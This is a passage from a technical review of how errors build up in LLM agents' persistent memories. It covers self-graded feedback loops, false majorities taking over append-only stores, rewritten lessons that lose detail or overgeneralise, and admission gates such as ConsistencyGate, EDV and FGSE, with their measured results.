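| 0.20 | 35% |
| 0.38 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 56% |
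| 0.60 | 72% |
| 0.68 or more | 100% |

With a stricter judge, the outcome can depend on how much of the store is wrong at the start. When ℓ = 0.10 and κ = 0.80, a store that starts less than about 82% wrong falls to 6% wrong, while one that starts above that level rises to 100%. A strict judge therefore does not guarantee recovery if an agent relies heavily on its memory and enough of that memory is already wrong.

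### What the BIRD measurements show

For each new question, the BIRD agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with its own queries and the grades it had given them. Asadolahi and colleagues calculated what fraction of the retrieved entries were wrong but marked as correct. The agent failed 32% of questions when none of the entries were wrongly marked as correct, and 61% when all of them were. A straight line fitted to all the data had a slope of κ = 0.38. The slope was also positive for simple (0.32), moderate (0.40) and challenging (0.34) questions.

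The line predicts a failure rate of 70% at the top end, where the measured rate was 61%. A line through the two endpoints would have a slope of 0.29 and predict a steady state of 39%. In the observed data, 42% of trusted entries were wrong, which is close to the steady state either line predicts and well above the 28% expected without feedback.

However, this is weaker evidence of feedback than it appears. The agent failed about 46% of the questions overall, and putting that rate into the one-step formula with the same judge gives a wrong share of 42% without any feedback term. An otherwise identical agent with no memory failed 47.6% of the questions, and a store built from its attempts with the same judge would have been 43% wrong. The no-feedback prediction is as low as 28% only because it assumes a clean memory would have cut the agent's failure rate to 32%.

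That 32% comes from questions whose retrieved entries happened to contain no trusted mistakes, and those questions may have been easier. Similar questions often concern the same database. If the agent misunderstands what a column means, it will probably get both the old question and the new one wrong, whether or not it reads its old answer. Separating the questions into three levels of difficulty removes only part of this problem.

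Another analysis by Asadolahi and colleagues raises the same doubt. Without rerunning the agent, they recalculated κ as if it had retrieved one, two, four or eight entries, and got 0.15, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.44. The agent had read only four entries, so the other four could not have influenced its answer, yet including them made the relationship stronger. This suggests that wrong neighbours are partly a sign of a difficult question rather than the cause of the failure.

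Stored mistakes probably lead to some new ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Asadolahi and colleagues report that the share of wrong entries rose during the run before levelling off, and that the agent did better when they lowered the grades of suspect entries and changed nothing else. The memory still helped slightly on average, since the agent scored 54.0% with it and 52.4% without it.

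### Runs that end mostly clean or mostly false

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case where the average share of wrong records is not a reasonable summary of what happens to a memory. It would be if the memory had a single steady state. (This is a different group from the one that studied agents' test files.) Their store is append-only, so the agent can add records but never change or delete them. It also has no judge, so every answer is stored.

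Each run concerns one invented fact, such as a figure for a company called Baldrix Holdings. The store starts with ten records, and in the main experiment nine of them give the same false figure, which differs from the true one by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picks eight records at random, asks the model for the figure, and adds the answer to the store.

Chen and colleagues ran five models on 44 facts each. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the records false and 39 with less than about a third false. Only 8 ended in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been spread evenly, so hardly any runs ended near the average.

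In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the eight records the model saw at the first step were false, but the runs ended very differently. In one, the model still gave the true answer at that step and did so in 148 of the 150 steps overall, which left the store 6.9% false. In the other, it repeated the false figure at the first step and did so in 146 steps overall, which left the store 99.4% false. The runs used different facts, which may explain why the first answers differed, but after that each answer made a similar one more likely.

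The state of the store after two steps indicated how the run would end in 12 of the first 15 runs, and the state after 30 steps was no more reliable, so the timing of a correction matters. The problem also occurred with more capable models. In a separate test of models that were then at frontier scale, 85% of runs ended with a mostly false store, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even then, the store still contains the one true record it started with, so the false share cannot exceed 159 in 160. When Chen and colleagues tested four models on stores that were 90% false, a single answer was right between 12.5% and 23.4% of the time. But when they retrieved records and asked eight times, the right answer appeared at least once for 62.5% to 75% of the facts.

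### The copy function and its threshold

Chen and colleagues explain the two endings with a copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that a model answers falsely when a fraction φ of the records it retrieves are false. They measured it by counting how often each model answered falsely after seeing zero to eight false records.

Let f be the false share of a store with n records. Averaging the copy function over the sets of records that the software might pick gives γ_eff(f), the probability that the next answer is false. The expected change at each step is then approximately

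(γ_eff(f) − f) / n.

If half the store is false, the false share tends to rise when the next answer has a 70% chance of being false and to fall when that chance is 30%. Because of the division by n, one answer changes the share less in a larger store.

The two endings occur only if the copy probability rises with the number of false records. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the model with a program that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved. In 113 of 300 runs, the store ended in the middle range, which almost never happened with real models.

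They also replaced each model with its measured copy function and simulated the same process. The simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within nine percentage points of the observed share for all five models. But the function has to be measured on enough facts. When they used only three, the simulation predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68.2% did.

In a store with very few false records, a false claim spreads if the model copies a lone false record with probability greater than 1/k, where k is the number of records retrieved. If a small share f of the stored records is false, the chance of retrieving a false one is about kf. If the model then copies it with probability γ, the next answer is false with probability about kfγ. The false share grows when kfγ > f, or γ > 1/k. With eight records retrieved, the threshold is one in eight. Retrieving more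 records lowers the threshold because each false record is retrieved more often, but it also gives the model more true records to compare it with.

This threshold predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs that used real facts instead of invented ones. It does not explain every outcome. When runs started at 90% false, the average drift for four of the five models was towards the truth, but most of those models' runs still ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues suspect that successive answers depend on each other in a way their equation leaves out.

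### How far the result applies to working agents

The experiment began with planted falsehoods, so it shows how a false claim spreads but not how often an agent would produce one. With invented facts, models also have no knowledge of their own to check the records against. When all the stored records gave the same false answer, models copied it every time for invented facts. In the test on 36 real capitals, they copied it 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Only 1.4% of the real-fact runs ended in the middle range, so the split into two endings does not depend on the facts being invented.

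How often runs end mostly false depends heavily on how the software retrieves records. Most working agents rank records by similarity instead of picking them at random. When Chen and colleagues switched from random selection to similarity ranking, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if the store started 10% false, but rose from 93% to 100% if it started 90% false. The ranking kept returning the same eight records, so the agent rarely saw its new answers and the store tended to keep the majority it started with, whether true or false.

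Most agents also don't answer the same question 150 times. The BIRD agent met each question only once, and a mistake about one database has little effect on questions about another. A large store may therefore behave like many small ones, some almost entirely wrong and others still free of mistakes. The 42% measured on BIRD would be the same whether the mistakes were concentrated in some topics or spread evenly across all of them, so a developer should also measure the wrong share separately for each database or type of task.

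## Errors introduced when experience is rewritten as lessons

An agent can have a correct verdict on every episode and still build a bad memory. The verdict establishes only whether the agent succeeded, so the memory writer still has to infer why it succeeded and when the same approach would work again.

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order in an online shop. The cancel button doesn't respond, so the agent switches to the desktop version of the page, tries again two minutes later and succeeds. The order status confirms the cancellation. The button had failed because the payment was still processing, and after two minutes it would have worked on either version of the page. The agent stores the lesson "to cancel an order, switch to the desktop page".

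The cause given in this lesson is wrong. The agent both changed the page and waited, and it cannot tell from one successful episode which of the two mattered.

The lesson is also too broad. It should cover only orders that are still in the warehouse, as the kettle was, because a customer has to return an order that has already shipped. Nothing in the episode identified this condition, so the lesson covers every order.

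A week later the agent cancels a magazine subscription, which requires a form and a month's notice. If the memory writer merges the two episodes into one procedure for cancelling purchases, the agent may look for a notice period when it cancels an order for a kettle.

Later rewrites can remove useful details. "Try again after two minutes if the button does not respond" might become "retry if necessary" and then "handle errors carefully", which is too general to help with this task.

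### A test with known rules

On ordinary tasks, it is hard to prove that a lesson is at fault rather than the episode behind it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of ACE) introduces ARC-AGI Stream, a test in which the researchers know the right lesson. It consists of puzzles in which coloured shapes on a grid change according to a hidden rule. The model sees example grids from before and after the change and writes a Python function that reproduces it. Each rule combines one of six ways of selecting shapes, such as taking the largest, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring.

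In the main experiments, the model also received correct code for every puzzle, so it had no false successes to learn from. The researchers compared a memory the model wrote in one pass over all the episodes with one it revised after each puzzle or small batch, as a deployed agent would. They ran similar tests on AlfWorld and other agent benchmarks.

These memories contain the same kinds of mistakes as the kettle lesson. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw both its successful and failed attempts, with the failures labeled. The failed attempts repeatedly included a line of code that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model turned this into a rule about straightening letter-like shapes, and two of its five final entries described that rule, though none of the puzzles used it. In another run, its lesson for a puzzle about shapes inside a frame included steps from two unrelated families of puzzles.

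Repeated rewriting also removed detail. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times while working on a puzzle that required recolouring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

The clearest case of lessons written too broadly came from AlfWorld, where GPT-5-nano rewrote a memory 200 times using successful episodes. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to always light objects with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved examining something under a lamp. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the starting memory, 22 with the final one, and 19 with no memory.

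An entry can also keep its record of success after its content changes. In ExpeL, where lessons collect votes, one entry began as specific advice on examining an object with a tool. It kept its votes each time the model replaced the text. After 200 updates it had 99 votes and the top rank, but it now advised the agent to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal.

### Failing puzzles it had already solved

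Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested whether a memory could make an agent worse on the very problems it came from. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, had it build a memory from them with the correct solutions at hand, and tested it on them again. It solved 18 with a memory written in one pass. With a memory that it had revised after every puzzle, it solved 10 after going through the set ten times. (The paper's abstract states that the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but 10 out of 19 is a success rate of 53%.)

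One run of ten passes over 19 puzzles left a single lesson in memory, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, delete it and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle that required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short function that passed all ten test grids. With the lesson, it mistook the coloured object for a frame, looked for shapes inside it, found none and returned an empty grid, failing all ten. The lesson was correct for one combination of which objects to select and how to change them, but memory contained nothing about other combinations.

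The size of the drop on the 19 puzzles is uncertain. Over ten repetitions, the model averaged 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the revised one, a gap of 14 points instead of the original 42. The 100% starting score was probably also too high, because the researchers chose these puzzles after the model had solved them. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time, it averaged 58.5% without memory. That average would have been at least 79% if the 33 included the original 19 and the model had solved all 19 every time.

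On the wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy after one pass of updates was 55.1%, only slightly lower than without memory. But the agent failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory apparently made the agent more reliable on the puzzles that its lessons fitted and left it unable to solve the rest. After ten passes, average accuracy had fallen to 38.5%, and the agent never solved 13 of the puzzles.

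### Rewritten lessons and raw episodes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory, to find out which part of the process causes the damage. The model worked through 400 puzzles with correct solutions and had to write something after each one. The scores are its accuracy on new puzzles from the same families.

| What the memory contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
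| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it could only add, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Raw episodes, described in words | 70.4% |
| Raw episodes, with the correct code | 76.6% |

Free rewriting removed most of the benefit of the experience. The gap between 43.2% and 76.6% is far larger than the variation between runs, and both memories came from correct solutions.

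But the gap does not show how much lessons hurt performance in general, because part of the best raw episodes' advantage came from working code that the model could adapt. Lessons that the model wrote without seeing its earlier lessons did about as well as raw episodes described in words.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Forbidding rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Also letting the model delete lessons added another 14 points, while hiding the earlier lessons instead of allowing deletion added 20. Old lessons may therefore do much of their harm by influencing how the model interprets new episodes.

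Hiding earlier lessons from the model does not always help. When the model processed eight puzzles at a time, it did slightly worse without them. It also could not tell what it had already written, so it accumulated almost five times as many entries and ran out of context. Updating less often is more practical. The model scored 59.0% when it could rewrite its lessons but did so only after every 32 puzzles.

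In a further test, four newer models managed their own memories through a coding agent and could inspect, revise or delete anything. All four improved at first and then declined. After 400 updates, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, compared with 78% without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18%, compared with 28%. GLM 5.2 was back at its starting score of 22%, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its starting score. The paper also reports declines from each model's peak, but these are probably exaggerated, since the best of several scores on 50 puzzles is partly luck.

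Prompt length doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers added unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Context collapse

A single rewrite can also erase most of a memory. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of ACE, call this context collapse and describe a case with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

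This single case does not show how often collapses happen. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recorded a similar collapse in AlfWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one ten-step procedure covering every type of task. Qwen3.5-27B completed 37 of 48 tasks before the merge and 24 after it. That was still 5 more than without memory, because the procedure kept some general steps.

ACE's small, separate updates avoid this danger, but its entries can still be wrong or too broad. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran seven memory systems for 400 updates on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, ACE's score fell furthest from its peak, by 50 points. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell by 10 points.

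### How the same error returns

Deleting a bad lesson and writing a new one from the original episodes may not remove the error. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent can infer the same lesson again from episodes in which it had followed that lesson.

Suppose the agent follows the kettle lesson for a month, switching to the desktop page before each cancellation. Most payments have already cleared, so most cancellations succeed. The memory now contains dozens of episodes in which the agent switched pages and succeeded, and none in which it cancelled without switching. If someone deletes the lesson, a model that reads these episodes is likely to write it again, with more apparent evidence than before. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

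Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar episodes and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance may describe actions that worked, set out a broader strategy, or warn against earlier failures. The system discards the guidance after the task.

The system chooses among these four options by looking up about ten similar past attempts. It gives each option the score

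average reward + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of attempts it looked up, n is the number that used the option, and c is 0.5. A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if the system had to write guidance, and closer and more recent attempts count for more. The second term gives rarely used options another chance. If N is ten, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one used four times gets 0.38.

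Wang and colleagues tested this on AlfWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They used Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after every round the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. These are the average results after the last round:

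| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Temporary lessons (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Raw episodes | 53.5% |
| Raw episodes and stored lessons | 49.3% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |

An agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so stored lessons still helped. But adding lessons to raw episodes lowered the average by four points.

Anti-Persistence also selects its guidance more carefully than the other systems, which could explain some of its lead. A narrower comparison avoids this problem by using two versions in which the agent could apply newly written guidance to the current task, but one version then discarded it while the other stored it for later tasks.

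| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases, especially for Llama-4-Scout, the weaker model. This is good evidence that storing lessons did harm in these settings, but it does not show that errors were reproducing, because a stored lesson can mislead the agent directly each time it is retrieved.

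The evidence that harmful lessons lead to new harmful lessons is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, lessons were flagged more often when the episodes they were drawn from had involved an earlier flagged lesson than when they hadn't. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent working on a hard type of task will retrieve old lessons about it, often fail and then write new ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such alternative explanations. They don't report the number of lessons in each group, and they did not recheck the totals against the original logs.

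Anti-Persistence would not prevent reproduction completely either. Temporary guidance still influences the episode, which the system keeps.

### When lessons are worth storing

The main argument for lessons is that raw episodes are long and full of details that matter only once. A rule such as "keep requesting pages until the service returns an empty one" takes one line and may work with services the agent has never used. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent cannot accumulate raw histories forever and will eventually have to abstract from them in some way.

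ACE provides the strongest results in favour of lessons. Zhang and colleagues compared its playbook with a prompt containing as many worked training examples as would fit. With labels, ACE beat the examples by 13.4 points on AppWorld, 6.0 on FiNER and 18.5 on Formula, where the examples were no better than an empty memory. These advantages are large, but ACE also went through the training tasks up to five times and used extra computation for reflection. Unlike many episode memories, the system with examples did not select the most relevant ones for each question.

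The advantage was much smaller when Zhang, Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison on 100 AppWorld tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE with labels scored 76%, against 73% for the best episode memory. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE without labels scored 74%, against 70%. Episode memory did better with the other two models, and with all three models tested on AlfWorld. The episode memories in the AppWorld comparison stored a short summary of each episode rather than the full log. A developer can therefore save much of the space without combining episodes into one rule.

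In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stored lessons beat raw episodes in only two of nine settings, by 1.1 and 0.3 points. Combining the two scored highest on ScienceWorld with Gemma, at 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Temporary lessons did not require more model calls on average, but the paper does not report how much text the calls contained, so it does not show how much context stored lessons would save.

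A correct lesson can be very useful. In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next either correct or incorrect versions of skills, both written by GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new lessons raised the success rate of a lesson memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that passed the screen could still hurt performance. Variation between runs is not reported for either test.

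An agent should usually keep the episodes, or a summary of each, and write guidance from them when a task needs it. A permanent lesson makes sense when the same rule applies to many tasks and the agent can test where the rule holds before storing it. To test the kettle lesson, the agent would need to try cancelling an unshipped order from the mobile page after the payment had cleared.

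## Checks before a memory is stored

Many memory systems would have stored the kettle lesson as soon as the model wrote it, without testing it. An admission gate is a check that decides whether the system stores a candidate entry. Gates differ mainly in what they compare the candidate with, which may be the text it came from, the entries already in memory, other attempts at the same task, or the results of new tests.

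Some gates select entries that are relevant, new or recent. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *ConsistencyGate* that such rules can't keep out errors. If a text says Alice graduated in 2012 and the model writes down 2015, the false entry is as relevant, new and recent as the true one would have been.

### Checking an entry against its source

ConsistencyGate handles single facts that a model has extracted from a message, document or tool result. The software shows a model the fact and its context, and asks how strongly the context supports the fact. A rating of 1 means full support, 0.5 means the context is ambiguous, and 0 means it contradicts the fact. The software asks K times, normally five, and stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7:

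(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ 0.7

Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.68, so the software would discard that fact.

Zhang and Li measure contamination, the share of stored entries that are wrong. They built three benchmarks, and half the candidates in each are false, so storing everything gives 50% contamination. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B. Given the even split, the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

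| Benchmark | Candidates | Wrong share of stored facts | True facts stored | False facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam (short synthetic texts) | 2,000 | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| LoCoMo-Contam (long conversations) | 100 | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| MSC-Contam (conversations about personal details) | 82 | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |

The first result is close to a best case, as Zhang and Li say. The texts are short and unambiguous, some of the false facts contain a clause that openly contradicts the text, and the same family of models generated and judged the benchmark. In the conversation benchmarks, a false fact differs from the true one in one detail, such as whether Caroline moved from Sweden or Germany.

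The gate lost 42% of the true facts in the long conversations. Its instructions require explicit support, but people often imply such facts or spread them over many messages. Using a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, helped but did not solve the problem. The wrong share on LoCoMo-Contam fell to 19.0%, and the gate kept 68% of the true facts.

The conversation figures may not measure the chance that a single fact passes. A control that stored facts at random with 60% probability kept 90% of the true facts on LoCoMo-Contam and 83% on MSC-Contam, instead of about 60%. This may be because the memory writer sometimes extracted several facts from one message, and the message counted as stored if any of them passed.

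On the synthetic texts, asking for ten ratings instead of one lowered Qwen's wrong share only from 6.9% to 5.6%. A model that misreads a passage once is likely to misread it again. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the wrong share from 6.9% to 1.2%.

Five ratings took about 0.26 to 0.36 seconds per fact. A faster variant reads the model's probability of answering "yes" from a single pass, which took less than 0.03 seconds. It worked at least as well on the synthetic texts, but it did worse with all four models on the long conversations.

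### When the gate compares an entry with memory

Chen and colleagues tested a consistency gate in an append-only experiment, where a model repeatedly answers one question from stored records and adds its answers to the store. The gate, which admits an answer only if it agrees with the majority, did great damage. When 90% of the starting records were false, all five models ended with stores that were 99.3% false, about the highest share possible.

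When nine of the ten starting records were false, some runs recovered without the gate, but none could with it, because a correct answer could not win a majority. When only 10% of the starting records were false, the gate helped or made no difference with every model.

These results are compatible with Zhang and Li's because the two gates can measure different things. A gate that compares an entry with its source measures faithfulness, and errors elsewhere in memory don't affect the result. If a gate instead compares the entry with records already in memory, it measures agreement, which is evidence of truth only while most of the relevant records are true.

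The second kind of gate is easy to build by accident. In the conversation benchmarks, ConsistencyGate looked up its supporting context in the agent's memory, where Zhang and Li had already put the true version of every tested fact. The benchmarks therefore measured agreement with a store that contained the right answers, and the gate still admitted many false facts. They don't show what happens when the false version arrives first, but Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the gate might then reject the true one. Because the true facts were always available, the benchmarks also could not show whether the gate improved the agent's later answers.

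A developer should therefore give the gate the original message or tool result. If a new entry conflicts with a stored one, the software can compare their sources instead of automatically rejecting the new entry.

Checking an entry against its source works only if the source is outside the memory store. In the append-only experiment, the model took each answer from the store, so a false answer would have matched the records it came from and passed the check. An outside source can also be wrong, and an accurate copy of it would still pass. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to checks that combine agreement with other evidence.

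### Independent attempts and unanimous review

Lessons are harder to check than facts because the agent draws them from episodes it may have misunderstood. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe one version of this problem, the self-confirmation trap, in which the agent makes an error during a task and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it.

In one example, a task's rules prohibit paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to use one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson still recommends the prohibited payment. An accurate note that the payment failed would not be a trap. An error that first appeared when the model wrote the lesson would also harm the memory, but it would not count as a trap either.

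Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), divides the work among three models:

1. Two models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's attempts.
2. A third model compares the four attempts with the task's rules and the tool feedback, then proposes one to three lessons.
3. The first two models review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Nobody gives the models correct answers, and the reviewers do not run new tests.

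Zhu and colleagues asked three annotators to judge lessons from retail customer-service tasks in which at least one attempt had failed. The annotators did not know which method had produced each lesson. They classified 22% of lessons as traps when an agent had reflected on its own single attempt, compared with 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model, and 5% for EDV. The number of lessons behind each percentage is missing, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown.

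A separate experiment shows that such lessons do harm. Zhu and colleagues selected new tasks for which the software retrieved a confirmed trap, then ran the agent 60 times with the lesson and 60 times without it. Removing the lesson reduced repetitions of the error from 50% to 30% and raised task success from 40% to 55%. Correcting the lesson instead raised success to 65%. Because the tasks were selected this way, the effect on an average task would be smaller.

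### Are the reviewers' errors independent?

Requiring two reviewers to both approve a lesson before it is stored helps most when they approve different wrong lessons. Zhu and colleagues had people label a set of proposed lessons, 20% of which were wrong, and compared the reviewers' decisions with those labels.

| Decision rule | Wrong lessons approved | Correct lessons approved | Wrong share of stored lessons |
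|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Reviewer A | 40% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer B | 32% | 88% | 8.3% |
| Both must approve | 12% | 82% | 3.5% |

If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would approve 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons. Both actually approved 12%, so this set shows no sign of shared errors. That is a much better result than the panels of judges had on factual questions, perhaps because these reviewers could consult written rules and tool feedback.

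But the evidence is limited. The smallest set that fits all the percentages exactly has 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong, and both reviewers would have approved only three of those 25. With so few cases, the true rate at which both approve a wrong lesson could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, so their mistakes could still overlap substantially.

The design can also spread errors. The reviewers are the same models that attempted the task, so they may approve a wrong lesson because they made the same mistake. The published instructions put the task's official rules and the lessons retrieved from memory in the same input field. Reviewers could therefore mistake a wrong lesson from an earlier task for a rule, and would then partly be checking whether a new lesson agrees with memory.

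With EDV, the agent completed 85.1% of customer-service tasks that had not contributed to the memory, compared with 81.1% using the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 76.4% with no memory. The final review explains only part of this improvement. On retail tasks that had contributed to the memory, the agent completed 88.6% with the review and 87.1% without it. Adding a similar two-model review to the four-attempt ReasoningBank raised its success rate only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

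Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens as reflecting on a single attempt, and the review accounted for about 0.10 of that. The total is surprisingly low for a method that makes four attempts instead of one, and Zhu and colleagues do not break it down further. They froze the memory before testing the agent, so they did not test whether the review can keep errors out of the memory while the agent continues to learn.

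### Trying to refute a lesson

Reviewers who only read about past attempts cannot find out what would happen if the agent followed the lesson somewhere else. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *When Should Agents Remember?*

A preliminary study tested lessons by adding them one at a time to an agent's memory and measuring how its scores changed on four groups of tasks. The groups were the original task and small variations of it, similar tasks on which the lesson should help, near misses that look similar but call for different behaviour, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on near misses, and lessons without clear conditions for their use did the most harm.

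Their gate, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), requires each lesson to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how a program can check this. The system then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it. By default, it stores the lesson only if all three of these conditions hold:

| Test cases | Number | Requirement |
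|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Attempts to refute the lesson, including near misses | 16 | At most 5% fail |
| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss is at most 1 point |

A refutation case counts as a failure if the lesson lowers the score or doesn't have its expected effect. If the lesson helps on similar tasks and fails mostly in one identifiable type of case, the system narrows the lesson's conditions and tests it once more. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

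In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101, more than a quarter of the candidates, helped enough on similar tasks to meet the first requirement, but the system rejected them because of the damage they did elsewhere. These lessons looked useful on the tasks where an agent would normally notice a benefit, but they failed an average of 22.8% of the refutation cases, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons.

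The comparison is partly circular, because the gate selects lessons that do well in these tests. Removing parts of the gate gives better evidence. Without the refutation cases, harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6% of those stored, and the agent's success rate on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Without the replay of earlier successes, the average loss on tasks the agent already solved rose from 1.3% to 5.2%, and WebArena success fell to 38.2%. When a language model, rather than a program, judged the lessons, success fell to 36.7%.

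Even a lesson that passes may fail fairly often. With 16 refutation cases, the 5% limit allows no failures, since one failure would be 6.25%. (The stored lessons' average of 1.3% must come from more cases or from repeated runs.) But a lesson that fails 10% of the time has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 cases (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). Tang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a version of the gate that uses new test cases and confidence limits instead of simple averages. That guarantee covers only cases like those the system tests.

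Replaying earlier successes can also make a correct lesson look harmful if some of those successes were false. Suppose an old test accepted code that counted admissions instead of patients, and the agent now learns to count patients. If the archive still uses the old test, the new lesson will appear to break a task that the agent could already do. The archive should therefore contain only tasks with trustworthy checks.

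FGSE also requires a lot of computation. Testing one lesson on 40 cases, with and without the lesson, takes up to 80 agent runs, and the system may propose three lessons after an episode. The agent also needs a safe copy of the environment, since it cannot cancel dozens of customers' orders to test one lesson. Most importantly, every test case needs a program to check the result, which rules out many of the tasks where agents have to grade themselves.

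### Rejecting contradictions with protected facts

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, by Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), proposes a broader set of controls called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). Before storing an update, the system would check it against a protected set of core facts and reject it if it contradicts them. When the agent reads from memory, a filter would check each entry's origin and age, and whether the current user may see it. The system would also keep an unchangeable log of the original observations and periodically correct the working memory against it.

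Lam and colleagues describe this as a theoretical design, not an implementation, and leave three hypotheses about its effects for others to test. Their main mathematical result bounds drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as a model rewrites its memory. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites may reach Tε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites would limit the total to about Nε, plus any error left after each correction. With 1,000 rewrites and a correction every 50, the limit would be about 50ε instead of 1,000ε.

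This result depends on the assumption that every correction works. That assumption fails if the model draws the same wrong lesson from the log each time, as Wang and colleagues' account of error reproduction suggests it might.

The write check also catches only updates that contradict a core fact, so the kettle lesson would pass unless a core fact already described how cancellation works. In the formal definition, the system accepts or rejects a set of updates as a whole, so one contradiction would discard every correct entry in the set. Lam and colleagues warn that a strict check could reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address, and that checking every update would slow the agent down. Recording dates would help with the address, because the old and new addresses can both be correct at different times.

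### Comparing the gates

The published results don't allow a ranking, because the gates handled different entries and the researchers measured different things.

| Gate | Wrong entries admitted | Useful entries lost | Extra work | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyGate, in conversations | 30% to 54% | 7% to 42% | Five short model calls per fact | A reliable source text |
| Agreement with the store | Nearly all, if most records are false | Nearly all, if most records are false | Not reported | A store that is mostly right |
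| EDV | 12% | 18% | Three more attempts, a comparison and two reviews per task | Rules and tool feedback |
| FGSE | Not reported; 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful | Not reported | Up to 80 agent runs per lesson | A program that checks every test case |
| SSGM | Untested | Untested | A contradiction check per update | Correct core facts |

None of these gates needs a person to label each new entry, but FGSE needs results that are almost as reliable as labels.

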